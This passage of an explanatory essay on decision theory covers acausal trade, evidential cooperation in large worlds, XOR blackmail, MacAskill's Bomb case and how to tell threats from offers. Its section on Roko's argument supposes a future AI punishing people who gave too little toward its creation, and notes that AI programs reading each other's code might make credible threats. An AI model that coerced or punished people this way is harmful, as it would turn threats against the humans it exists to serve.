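Halving the probability that the partner exists cuts the expected gain to a quarter, because the partner is half as likely to exist and gives half as much if he does. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". Anything else that makes both sides expect less of each other has the same effect, such as doubt about the other's values or about whether he would defect.

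Knowing for certain that there are fewer partners is less damaging. If an agent has *n* partners and helping several at once takes as many resources as helping each separately, she gains *n*/2, so losing half of them halves her gain. The loss is more than proportional only if one action can help several partners with fewer resources than separate actions would take.

The square in Armstrong's result also depends on how quickly an agent's own losses rise as she helps more. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers two types of agent who divide their resources between their own projects and the other type's. If a project's value grows with the square root of the resources put into it, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of each type's belief in the other, as in Armstrong's example. If the value grows with the logarithm, the gains fall more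 slowly. In the logarithmic case, the last resources an agent spends on her own project add little to it and would add a lot to a neglected one, so a fairly unlikely partner can still be worth helping.

Armstrong had expected to find deep theoretical problems, but by the end of the series he thought most of the obstacles were practical. Agents may be too unusual for anyone to guess that they exist, they may have incompatible ideas of fairness, or their makers may have designed them not to trade. He acknowledged that a huge number of possible partners might make up for these obstacles.

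### Deals with agents who never exist

Some people propose extending acausal trade to partners who never exist. They argue that all possible agents, before knowing which of them would exist, would have agreed to serve a weighted mixture of everyone's values, so those who do exist should honour the agreement. This resembles counterfactual mugging, except that chance determines who exists instead of how a coin lands. A predictor might tell an agent that someone with radically different values was equally likely to have been born in her place. Should she put some effort into those values because the other person would have done the same for hers?

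Armstrong thinks not, because an agent who already exists gains nothing from it. He accepts that an agent who expects to meet predictors will gain by becoming, in advance, someone who pays in counterfactual mugging. But if she first hears of the game when the predictor announces that she has lost, it is too late to gain from becoming such a person. He compares this with a version in which the predictor replaces the coin with the statement that 17 × 19 = 323. The agent may not know at first whether this is true, but she does better to check it than to commit to paying while in doubt.

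An agent could not have committed herself before she existed. "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late," as Armstrong puts it in *Acausal trade*. He allows a few exceptions: the agent might be a simulation run before anyone exists, or a network of other agents might enforce the agreement. The worlds in which she was never born might also be real, and she might care what happens in them, but then she is just trading with a distant partner.

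This argument is strong against anyone who became updateless for profit, but weaker against an agent who follows Dai's rule as he wrote it. She weighs possible worlds by their prior probability, including those where she doesn't exist, so she judges the deal good if the unborn agent would have served her values there. A TDT agent who updates on every observation that her own output did not help bring about would agree with Armstrong. The 2010 claim that an agent makes every beneficial trade therefore covers more deals for the agent who follows Dai's rule than for this TDT agent.

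### Cooperation through correlation

The agents in Armstrong's rooms have to work out what their partners would do. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that agents can cooperate without modelling one another in any detail, as long as they reason alike. He starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Hofstadter writes to twenty people, who must each reply "C" or "D" without consulting the others. Anyone who answers C gives each of the other players $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. Hofstadter tells them in the letter that he chose them because they think about such problems in similar ways.

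Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. A lone defector gets $43, and D is better whatever the others do, so a CDT agent answers D. Hofstadter argued that a player should answer C because people who think as she does will probably reach the same answer. He called this superrationality.

The condition for giving applies here with a small change. Answering C costs $5, and each additional cooperator brings in $2, so C is better if choosing it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. With 19 other players, each one's probability of cooperating would have to rise by about 13 percentage points on average, which is a lot to expect of strangers. With a billion other players, a tiny correlation would be enough.

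Oesterheld therefore turns to physics. There may well be a universe so large, or so many universes, that vast numbers of thinking beings exist, some of whom reason about these problems as humans do. They can't affect one another, but some of them care about what happens elsewhere. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a place where little suffering remains. Reducing it further would raise her own utility by 1. She could instead raise the utility of distant agents with other values by 100, for example by creating a happy society that produces interesting art. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art has already made her world about as interesting as it can be, and could relieve a great deal of suffering there with little effort. If each helps the other's cause, both do better.

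Oesterheld works out a simplified case with *n* agents whose decisions match perfectly. Each can produce *b*ᵤ units of value for herself or *b*ₒ units for each of *k* others chosen at random. If one helps, they all do, and each helper has a *k*/*n* chance of choosing any given agent. An agent can therefore expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒ = *k* × *b*ₒ, and she should help if

*k* × *b*ₒ > *b*ᵤ

An agent who can help only one other agent should do so whenever she can do more for that agent's values than for her own, however many agents elsewhere defect. This argument assumes perfect correlation and identical choices, which is unrealistic, as Oesterheld says. When agents have different resources and options, they must also decide how to divide the gains, and he proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

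In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that an agent X may help Y even when Y could never do anything for X. Helping Y makes it more likely that X will be helped by other agents, whose position toward X is roughly the same as X's toward Y. The agents don't need to check that the others have kept their side, just as a player facing a copy of herself doesn't need to check what the copy did.

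Knowing too much about the other players can prevent this kind of cooperation, a point Oesterheld sums up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In another of his examples, a player about to mail her answer, C, meets a postal worker who has become nearly perfect at predicting replies. He tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own answer now gives her hardly any further evidence about theirs, so on evidential grounds she switches to D. The postal worker has told all the other players much the same thing, which is why most of them defect. An updateless player chooses her answer as if she hadn't heard the prediction, and cooperates.

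A player cannot exempt himself from cooperating and still count on others who reason the same way to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. The same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to exempt herself, and everyone else in the group to do likewise, so they all defect.

Treutlein has shown that cooperation of this kind can be an equilibrium. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which players' beliefs may link one person's action to another's, and each player's action must have the highest expected value given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, though it is not an ordinary equilibrium. Treutlein proves that in his model any outcome that is better than an ordinary equilibrium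 for some players, and worse for none, is a dependency equilibrium. This is part of what the 2010 claim needs, at least for evidential agents. But the proof doesn't show that agents would come to hold such linked beliefs, and it covers so many outcomes that we can't use it to predict which one they would reach.

### Do agents who reason alike want different things?

Nobody on Earth should expect their decisions to correlate strongly with a distant stranger's. Oesterheld replies that a large number of agents can make up for weak correlations. If cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it produces ten million extra cooperators on average. He argues that this is not a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because a billion nearly independent small chances make millions of extra cooperators almost certain. His reply depends on that independence,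 since a 1% chance of influencing everyone and a 99% chance of influencing no one would be the kind of gamble he wants to avoid.

Some distant agents might also correlate negatively with us, so that they would be more likely to defect if we cooperated. Oesterheld doubts that there are many of them, since learning that one agent had cooperated would normally raise our estimate of how many others do. Correlations within a large group also can't be strongly negative on average. If we score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs among *n* agents can be as high as ¼ but can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero when *n* is large. Oesterheld grants that his argument from this limit depends on how likely one thinks the various patterns of correlation are.

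A more serious objection is that the agents who decide as we do may mostly be those who want what we want, and there is nothing to gain by trading with them. Treutlein's model shows how much this matters. When an agent compromises, so does everyone of her type elsewhere, and each of them does a little less for the values they share. The compromise benefits her only if

(share of other types) × (gain from each) > (share of her own type) × (loss from each)

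The shares are those she expects among the agents whose decisions correlate with hers. If half of these agents have other values, each of that half need only give her more than each agent of her own type gives up. If only one in a hundred has other values, each such agent must give her more than 99 times what each agent of her own type gives up. A bigger universe doesn't help, because it adds agents of both types in the same proportion.

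Oesterheld thinks decision theories are compatible with nearly any values, so a shared way of deciding shouldn't imply shared goals. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, answers that a shared decision theory is far from enough to link two agents' decisions. (ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the later name for Oesterheld's idea.) The agents must also process evidence in similar ways and have received compatible evidence. He doubts that a person's decisions are reliably linked even to their own decisions on another day, in a different mood. Agents from unrelated origins would meet these conditions only if they happened to converge, which is unlikely. He concludes that the agents linked to us either have roughly our values or have values we can't predict.

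In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. He applies the model to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably holds for advanced AI systems too.

Both sides rely heavily on intuition. Buhler admits that part of his own argument does, and Oesterheld suspects that no simple general account explains how different agents' decisions correlate. Still, Buhler and DiGiovanni seem to have the stronger case about human conduct, because Treutlein's condition is very hard to meet when most correlated agents share one's values.

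### Trading without knowing the partner

It is hard to help even a well-correlated partner without knowing what he wants. In the earlier example, a gift costs the giver 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient. If giving raises the probability of a return gift by 0.8, and each side has a probability *h* of choosing something the other values, the expected return is 0.8 × 5 × *h*, so giving is worthwhile only if *h* is more than 25%. If a badly chosen gift does as much harm as a good one does good, *h* has to be more than 62.5%. If such a gift is as likely to harm as to help, no correlation is strong enough to justify giving it.

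Oesterheld concedes that nobody can say what distant civilisations would want us to do about marijuana or the death penalty, but he thinks biological and cultural evolution provide weak evidence about which values are common. He therefore recommends general steps, namely encouraging cooperation and moral reflection and making sure that our descendants, who will be better at finding out what distant agents want, take up the matter. Buhler doubts that even this evidence is usable. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspects that any efforts we made now would look misguided in hindsight even if the decision theory behind them proved correct. Buhler advises presuming that the idea changes nothing in practice until someone produces good evidence that it does.

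The question-and-answer post *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* offers a partial reply. Agents in very different circumstances may still face a similar abstract choice about whether to commit themselves to serving the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. If they all make that commitment, the differences between their concrete options matter less. But they would still need to work out what those values are, and the post also mentions unpublished work arguing that differences in the agents' options make the whole idea irrelevant. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, does not currently treat this research as a priority, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

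The post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that a powerful civilisation might simulate worlds like ours to learn who will hold power in them, what those people will value and whether they will want to trade. The civilisation would then be like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. But the agent in that problem knows what the opaque box might hold and what the predictor rewards. A human who can't tell what the simulators want, or what they would give in return, still has no particular reason to give them anything.

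An agent in this position will therefore act on her own values whichever of the theories she follows. If she follows TDT, this is consistent with the 2010 claim, because that claim covers only beneficial trades and she can't identify any. An updateless agent can add a policy of giving later if she learns enough to do it well. She gives up little by adopting it now, and a partner who can predict the policy has no reason to care how soon she carries it out. Yudkowsky's advice to leave such trades to a trustworthy future AI is a policy of this sort. But as a contribution to the LessWrong discussion *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out, choosing policies updatelessly helps agents use coordination they already have and doesn't create it between agents who had never thought of each other.

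## The argument for refusing threats, and where it fails

A potential victim of blackmail wants the blackmailer to predict that he won't pay, whereas an agent who hopes to trade with someone she cannot contact wants him to predict that she will give. Suppose a blackmailer makes threats only for money and can foresee how each victim will respond. If she threatens a man who will refuse, she gets nothing and must either carry out the threat at her own expense or drop it, so she does better to leave him alone. His policy of refusing protects him, and he loses nothing by it because he never has to act on it.

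How likely he must be to refuse depends on what she would lose by carrying out the threat. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example demands $1,000 and would lose $1,000,000 herself if he refused. If *p* is the probability that he pays, sending the letter is worth, on average,

$1,000 × *p* − $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is above about 99.9%, so a man who refused at random one time in a thousand would be a bad target. The restaurant critic who expects a free dinner is harder to deter. He stands to gain $80 or lose an evening worth $50, so his threat is worth making if the chance that the owner gives in is above 38%. To deter him, she has to be someone who would charge him most of the time.

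The argument also requires the victim to go on refusing after a threat has arrived. CDT and EDT agents can't do this unless they have bound themselves to refuse, which both would pay to do beforehand. Binding takes foresight and may cost money, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to do the act predictably without being bound. An FDT agent that has received a blackmail letter wouldn't want to follow CDT even for the next five minutes, because it expects that a procedure that made such exceptions would attract more letters.

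### A letter that brings only news

CDT and EDT agents both pay that blackmailer. They part company in a case known as XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also predicts what he would do if he received a certain letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds:

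- the house has no termites, and he will pay on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and he will not pay on receiving the letter

The letter explains all this. Assume that she never makes a mistake. There are then four possibilities:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| **He would pay** | letter arrives, he loses $1,000 | no letter, he loses $1,000,000 |
| **He would refuse** | no letter, he loses nothing | letter arrives, he loses $1,000,000 |

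An EDT agent who gets the letter reasons that if he pays, the house must be free of termites, and if he refuses, it must have them. Losing $1,000 is much better news than losing $1,000,000, so he pays. Knowing himself well doesn't help, because he pays even if he is already sure that he will. Anyone who can predict him can therefore collect $1,000 by arranging to deliver good news.

A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying now can't change whether the house has termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because he considers what would follow if his decision procedure returned "pay", and that would change whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. If the house has a 1% chance of termites, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000.

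The two agents would also disagree about what would have happened had they paid. The FDT agent, who has just learned from the letter that he has termites, would say the letter would never have come. The CDT agent would say it would have come anyway, which means that a predictor who never errs would have erred. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this answer as a symptom of the fault that makes CDT agents pay in ordinary blackmail.

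| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackmail over a secret** | pay | pay | refuse |
| **XOR blackmail** | refuse | pay | refuse |

An EDT agent who chose his policy before any letter came would refuse in XOR blackmail too, since his policy is no evidence about termites. If an EDT agent is mistaken to pay, the mistake comes from choosing after he has taken the letter into account. XOR blackmail also isn't much of a threat. The letter-writer never touches the house, and refusing her doesn't prevent any damage. It only keeps him from paying her when the house has no termites.

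### When paying is the better policy

In ordinary blackmail, a refuser's safety depends on how much less often people threaten him. Let *t*ₚ be the chance that someone threatens him if he is a payer, and *t*ᵣ the chance if he is a refuser. Suppose that paying costs $1,000, that the harm is $1,000,000, and that blackmailers always carry out their threats against people who refuse. A payer then loses *t*ₚ × $1,000 on average and a refuser loses *t*ᵣ × $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy only if

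*t*ᵣ / *t*ₚ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1/1,000

Refusing is better only if refusers receive fewer than one threat for every thousand that payers receive. If a blackmailer threatens every payer, an FDT agent therefore starts to pay at an error rate of one in 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent would pay at 0.011%, but this must be a slip, probably for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

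Even if predictors make no errors, a refuser might receive threats from blackmailers who don't predict anyone. Suppose one blackmailer in 200 sends letters to everybody and always carries out the threat, while the rest predict perfectly and write only to payers. For every 200 letters a payer receives, at a total cost of $200,000, a refuser receives one and loses $1,000,000. An agent who follows UDT or FDT will therefore pay. If only one blackmailer in 5,000 were indiscriminate, a payer would lose $5,000,000 for every $1,000,000 a refuser lost, and the same agent would refuse.

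The threshold is simply the demand divided by the harm, so small demands are the hardest to refuse:

| Demand | Harm | Refuse only if refusers receive fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 threat for every 1,000,000 that payers receive |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 for every 1,000 |
| $80 | $2,000 | 1 for every 25 |
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 99 for every 100 |

A victim who can recognise an indiscriminate blackmailer can adopt a policy of paying her and refusing the rest, since refusing wouldn't have kept her away. But the others then have a reason to pretend to be indiscriminate, or even to become so, which a blackmailer who follows a timeless theory might well consider. If the victim can't tell them apart, he needs one answer for all of them, and the better answer depends on the threshold.

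For refusal to work, the blackmailer must also respond to the victim's policy. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill notes that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. In his example, Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both, so the predictor just asks where people come from. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent would treat this as a mere statistical correlation and take both boxes. By the same reasoning, the agent would pay a blackmailer who chose her victims by nationality, since refusing would not affect whether she threatened him.

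Defenders of FDT answer that such regularities usually have a cause. If one Scot in ten chooses this way because of the same childhood fairy tale, a Scot in that group who imagines deciding differently should imagine the rest of the group deciding differently too. Their refusal would deter a blackmailer only if she had enough to lose. Someone who needs to be 99.9% sure of payment would stop blackmailing Scots if a tenth of them refused, but the critic, who needs only a 38% chance, would continue.

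All this conflicts with the 2010 claim as Yudkowsky worded it. An updateless agent does not ignore every threat, because he pays when enough threateners act without considering how he will respond. One could save the wording by denying that an indiscriminate demand is blackmail, but then the claim depends on how blackmail is defined. A TDT agent seems even more willing to pay, since he may give in whenever he learns that the blackmailer has misjudged him.

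### Roko's argument

The argument that provoked the 2010 claim involves a threat that nobody sends. In the version with Alice and Bob, Alice is a possible donor living now, and Bob is the AI that Roko feared would punish people for giving too little. Bob would want them to have given more because larger donations would have made his creation more likely. Roko thought Bob would single out people who had considered this argument, because they were the most likely to be able to model him. If Alice models Bob and finds that he would punish her for giving too little, she has a reason to give.

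Bob has his own sum to do. Let *v* be what Alice's donation is worth to him and *k* the cost of punishing her. Let *p*₁ be the probability that she gives if his policy is to punish refusers, and *p*₀ the probability that she gives if it isn't. The policy is worth having only if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *v* > (1 − *p*₁) × *k*

The left side contains the same difference in probabilities that determined whether a gift was worthwhile in acausal trade. If Alice would refuse no matter what she learned about Bob, that difference is zero, and a policy of punishing her only makes him worse off.

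The difference could even be negative. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one commenter told Roko that threats of torture would be more likely to make people storm the organisation building the AI than send it money. Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob.

In a 2014 Reddit thread, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the threat would fail. The most obvious obstacle, in his view, is that Bob gains nothing by carrying it out. This is how a CDT agent reasons, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it isn't decisive. Anyone who rejects CDT because it recommends defecting against a twin also rejects the simplest reason to think Bob wouldn't carry out the threat.

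Yudkowsky's next reason was that Alice doesn't know enough to be blackmailed. Blackmail would need the same kind of mutual knowledge as cooperation between TDT agents, and he believed that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a victim even if they tried.

He added that Bob has an incentive to bluff, because Bob does best if Alice believes he will punish her and he then doesn't. Alice can rule out a bluff only if she knows Bob very well. Two AI systems that badly wanted to cooperate might make the effort to learn that much about each other, but Alice has no reason to, because learning that much about Bob would only give him a motive to hurt her.

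Lack of knowledge and bluffing both reduce *p*₁ − *p*₀. If Alice can't distinguish a Bob who would punish her from a Bob who is bluffing, she behaves the same way towards both, so Bob gains nothing by being willing to punish her. That seems a good reason for people not to worry about Roko's scenario. It is less reassuring for two programs that can read each other's code, since they may have the knowledge that Alice lacks. Yudkowsky said that there were further obstacles, which he preferred not to describe in case someone found a way around them. Nobody had proved whether Alice was safe.

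### Refusing when the threat is real

Even if refusing threats is the better policy on average, it may be the wrong thing to do once a threat has arrived. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published an objection of this kind in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone whose indiscretion will become public and ruin him unless he makes a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks that he should obviously pay. The FDT agent refuses because refusers seldom receive such demands, but this one has already received a demand and can no longer prevent it.

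In 2022 a reader of Schwarz's post replied that an FDT agent would pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes threatened people regardless of what they would do. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but insisted that the FDT agent would still refuse some highly reliable blackmailer. Both are right, because if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent pays a $1 demand unless refusers receive less than a millionth as many threats as payers. No human blackmailer is nearly that selective, so in practice the FDT agent would nearly always pay, as Schwarz thinks it should. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the remaining cases from premises that the other accepts.

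Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents end up better off. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its whole life should count this. But the engineer would also have to consider what else the agent might meet, including someone who gives worse options to anyone who follows FDT.

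Yudkowsky and Soares exclude that kind of environment, claiming only that FDT agents do at least as well as their rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma. Schwarz offers a harder case, which he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no children", he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. An FDT agent therefore has children, while a CDT agent doesn't and has a better life.

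A reader objected that the father can't have faced the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the son only needs reason to believe that his father did. Yudkowsky and Soares might say that Procreation is unfair because the outcome depends on the father's choice as well as the son's. But they acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness, and Schwarz suspects that any definition that made FDT agents win would be designed for that purpose.

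Schwarz suggests another way to make someone refuse blackmail, which is to change what he wants. A proud man who would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit to her will refuse even if he follows CDT, and blackmailers who know this will avoid him. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason. But pride is less selective than a policy, because a proud man will also refuse the indiscriminate blackmailer, whom his pride can't deter, and lose the million. And if he likes revenge enough to suffer for it, he can make believable threats of his own.

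### The bomb in the box

MacAskill gives the starkest version of the objection in a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She erred only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict his actions again.

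CDT and EDT agents take Right and lose $100. An FDT agent takes Left, reasoning that if his procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, so there would be no bomb and he would save $100. Given the prior odds, this policy has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of killing him, so it is better than taking Right unless he considers death worse than losing $10²⁶.

MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. An FDT agent violates this principle in Bomb, which MacAskill finds less plausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

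His description doesn't say whether the simulated agent also saw a bomb. If it saw something else, then what the real agent does on seeing the bomb may have had no bearing on the prediction, and the agent can justifiably take Right. A later restatement of the case fixes this by basing the prediction on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

Unlike a blackmailer, the dead predictor also isn't trying to get anything, so the agent can't deter her. In another example, the predictor does have a motive. An emperor enjoys watching his bear chase prisoners, but he prefers not to release it on anyone who won't run, because that spoils its training. A prisoner shouts that he will stand still. The emperor, who can tell with 99% accuracy whether people mean what they say, decides that the prisoner is lying and opens the cage. The prisoner now has a 25% chance of escape if he runs and none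 if he stands still. An FDT agent stands still anyway, because before the emperor decides, a prisoner who really would stand still has a 99% chance of survival, compared with about 26% for one who would run.

Defenders of FDT think that critics should judge the agent's policy rather than how it turns out in one unlucky case. On their view, the agent who burns in Bomb made a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and losing it doesn't show that he should have bet differently. If we draw Bomb as a game tree, with the predictor's possible error as a chance event, taking Left is the best policy for the tree as a whole. The CDT agent also requires the plan to be best from every point that he might reach. Both standards are well defined, and the dispute is about which of them a rational agent has to meet.

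The comparison with gambling is imperfect because a gambler whose horse has lost can't take his money back, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right. His sacrifice in taking Left benefits only the versions of himself who would have found no bomb, as the odds suggested, and saved $100. Dai's updateless agent cares about them because his utility function covers every way the world might go. This kind of function can't express the preference of someone who cares only about the person looking at the bomb, and many people plausibly have such preferences.

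One reader of Schwarz's post tried to close this gap by arguing that a man facing a blackmailer can't assume he is real. He might exist only in the blackmailer's calculation of what would happen if she threatened him, and his own decision settles whether he does. He is almost certainly real if he pays, and probably hypothetical if he refuses. Schwarz answered that he knew he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. This seems right if the blackmailer merely reasons about her victims, but it is harder to be sure if she runs detailed simulations of them.

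MacAskill would separate the question of which disposition is best from the question of which act is right, as moral philosophers often do. A utilitarian can believe that people should follow simple rules against lying, because they do more good that way, and still believe that a particular lie was right. A victim of blackmail could likewise be glad to be the kind of person who refuses, yet think he ought to pay now that the letter has come. The reply is that a theory of choice shouldn't separate dispositions from acts in this way. If CDT implies that its followers should stop being the sort of people who act on CDT, that is a reason to doubt what it implies about how they should act.

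### Theories of commitment

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Nearly everyone accepts that a person who could bind himself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. One proposal builds on this by treating FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of rational choice. A person makes a single general resolution now to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. When a blackmail letter comes later, he refuses in order to keep that resolution, much as he might get up early because he decided to the night before. He needn't believe that he can influence the past. Schwarz can still call the refusal irrational at the moment it happens, but he and FDT's defenders will predict the same behavior.

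This suits the 2010 claim quite well, because the claim is about what agents will do, not whether their refusals are rational. Objections like Schwarz's and MacAskill's may show that people ought not to follow FDT, but not that an agent who follows it will pay.

The difficulty is timing. A resolution can cause a blackmailer to leave someone alone only if she makes her prediction after he makes the resolution, or at least foresees that he will make it. A CDT agent would therefore adopt the new policy for future predictions and keep the old one for predictions already made. Supporters of the proposal answer that hardly anyone has predicted human beings closely enough for this gap to matter. That seems true of people, but it might be false of an AI system whose makers or rivals ran copies of it before it had made any resolution.

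A person also might not be able to keep such a resolution in front of a live bomb, but that is a question for psychology. Blackmailers can make resolutions too. If enough of them resolve to punish every refuser, whatever their victims have resolved, the threshold favours them and a victim does best by committing to pay.

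## Telling a threat from an offer

The argument for refusing blackmail assumes that the victim can recognise it. Someone who refused every proposal of the form "give me this and I'll do that" would attract few blackmailers, but she also couldn't buy anything. A proof of the 2010 claim therefore needs a way to tell trades from threats that an agent could apply to a stranger.

### One game with two descriptions

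In a simple model of extortion, the target either pays or refuses, and the extorter either spares him or harms him. The extorter's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Extorter spares | Extorter harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | −1, −100 |
| **Target pays** | 10, −10 | 9, −110 |

The extorter demands 10 and threatens to harm the target if he doesn't get it. Carrying out the threat would leave the extorter worse off by 1 and the target worse off by 100.

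Now take Carl, who is clearing out his flat and has a wardrobe to get rid of. If his neighbour Dora takes it, he saves 1 on removal, and she gets a wardrobe worth 100 to her. He tells her that she can have it for 10 and that otherwise it goes to the dump. Carl's payoff comes first:

| | Carl hands it over | Carl dumps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dora refuses** | 1, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **Dora pays** | 11, 90 | 10, −10 |

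Dora's payoffs are the target's plus 100, and Carl's are the extorter's plus 1. Utility has no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of one person's payoffs doesn't change what anyone should do, and the two tables describe the same game. Most people would still call the first demand extortion and the second an offer of a cheap wardrobe. A rule based only on payoffs would have to prescribe the same choice for Dora and the target.

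We see the two cases differently because we assume different default outcomes, meaning what would have happened if nobody had demanded anything. We suppose that the extorter would have left his target alone and that Dora would have had no wardrobe.

Armstrong builds the default into a definition in *extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter can let the default happen or make a threat. If he makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or drops it. This is extortion if:

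- surrender is the best outcome for the extorter
- surrender is worse for the victim than the default
- carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than dropping it, and worse than the default
- carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default

The last condition excludes ordinary haggling. A buyer may threaten to walk away, but if he does, the seller is no worse off than before he came in. The extortion game meets all four conditions if the default is that the extorter leaves the target alone. Carl's proposal meets all four if he would otherwise have given Dora the wardrobe, but fails the last one if she would otherwise have had no wardrobe.

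The definition is exact, but applying it depends on the default, and people often disagree about what that is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, the default was arguably nuclear war, and hardly any demand counts as extortion when the default is that bad.

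Armstrong also imagines a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This looks like pure blackmail, but the couple may have wandered into a photograph of something else, and he may be charging for the loss of a good picture. Or he may work near places where couples meet in secret because photographers who work elsewhere go out of business.

Armstrong thinks most defaults come from norms in practice, and that agreeing on a default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, since people can adjust to it. This may be true within a society, but it doesn't help two agents who have never been in contact and can't assume they share any norms.

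### A default that could not have happened

Nesov asks why the default should matter to the victim. In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, he points out that by the time she has to choose, the blackmailer has already made his demand. If he was bound to make it, it was never possible that he would leave her alone. She can only pay or suffer the harm. Escaping the harm is a benefit compared with suffering it, so the blackmailer seems to be selling her what Nesov calls a "charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

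One reply in the discussion was that the victim could have prevented the demand by convincingly committing to refuse, whereas no commitment of hers could have created a generous god to hand her $1,000. So the world without the demand seems relevant in a way that the world with the god does not.

Nesov agreed that people make this distinction easily but wanted to know what justifies it. If the blackmailer was certain to make his demand, both worlds are impossible, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. An agent that reasons about programs therefore needs a rule for which consequences to draw and which to ignore, and FDT also lacks this rule.

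Nesov suspected that the word "blackmail" describes a feeling rather than a property of the situation. On his view, we have this feeling when our minds have already concluded, by reasoning we can't observe, that we shouldn't cooperate. If he is right, the advice not to give in to blackmail leaves the difficult part, deciding what counts as blackmail, to intuition.

He later offered a tentative definition based on counterfactual mugging. Someone who pays the $100 in counterfactual mugging accepts a loss in the actual world to make another possible world better, while a blackmail victim who refuses accepts a loss to make the actual world less likely. By this definition, someone is facing blackmail if she wishes the situation weren't happening and the right response is whatever makes it least probable.

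Another participant objected that this also describes the blackmailer. A man who threatens to set off a bomb that would kill him too commits himself to a loss in the possible world where his victim defies him, to make that world less likely. Nesov answered that the blackmailer, unlike the victim, could also have decided not to threaten anyone, so he controls more than the probability of being defied. The discussion ended without an example that both accepted.

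A simpler version leaves out the default and compares reputations. A proposal is a threat if the person who receives it does better by being known to refuse such proposals, and an offer if she does better by being known to accept them. If an extorter can predict people perfectly, a target known to pay loses 10 and a target known to refuse loses nothing, so the extorter's demand is a threat. If a baker sells a loaf for $4 to a customer who values it at $6, a customer known to pay gains $2 and one known to refuse goes without bread, so the baker's proposal is an offer. One participant in Nesov's discussion said that he wants a threatener to pick someone else and a trader to pick him.

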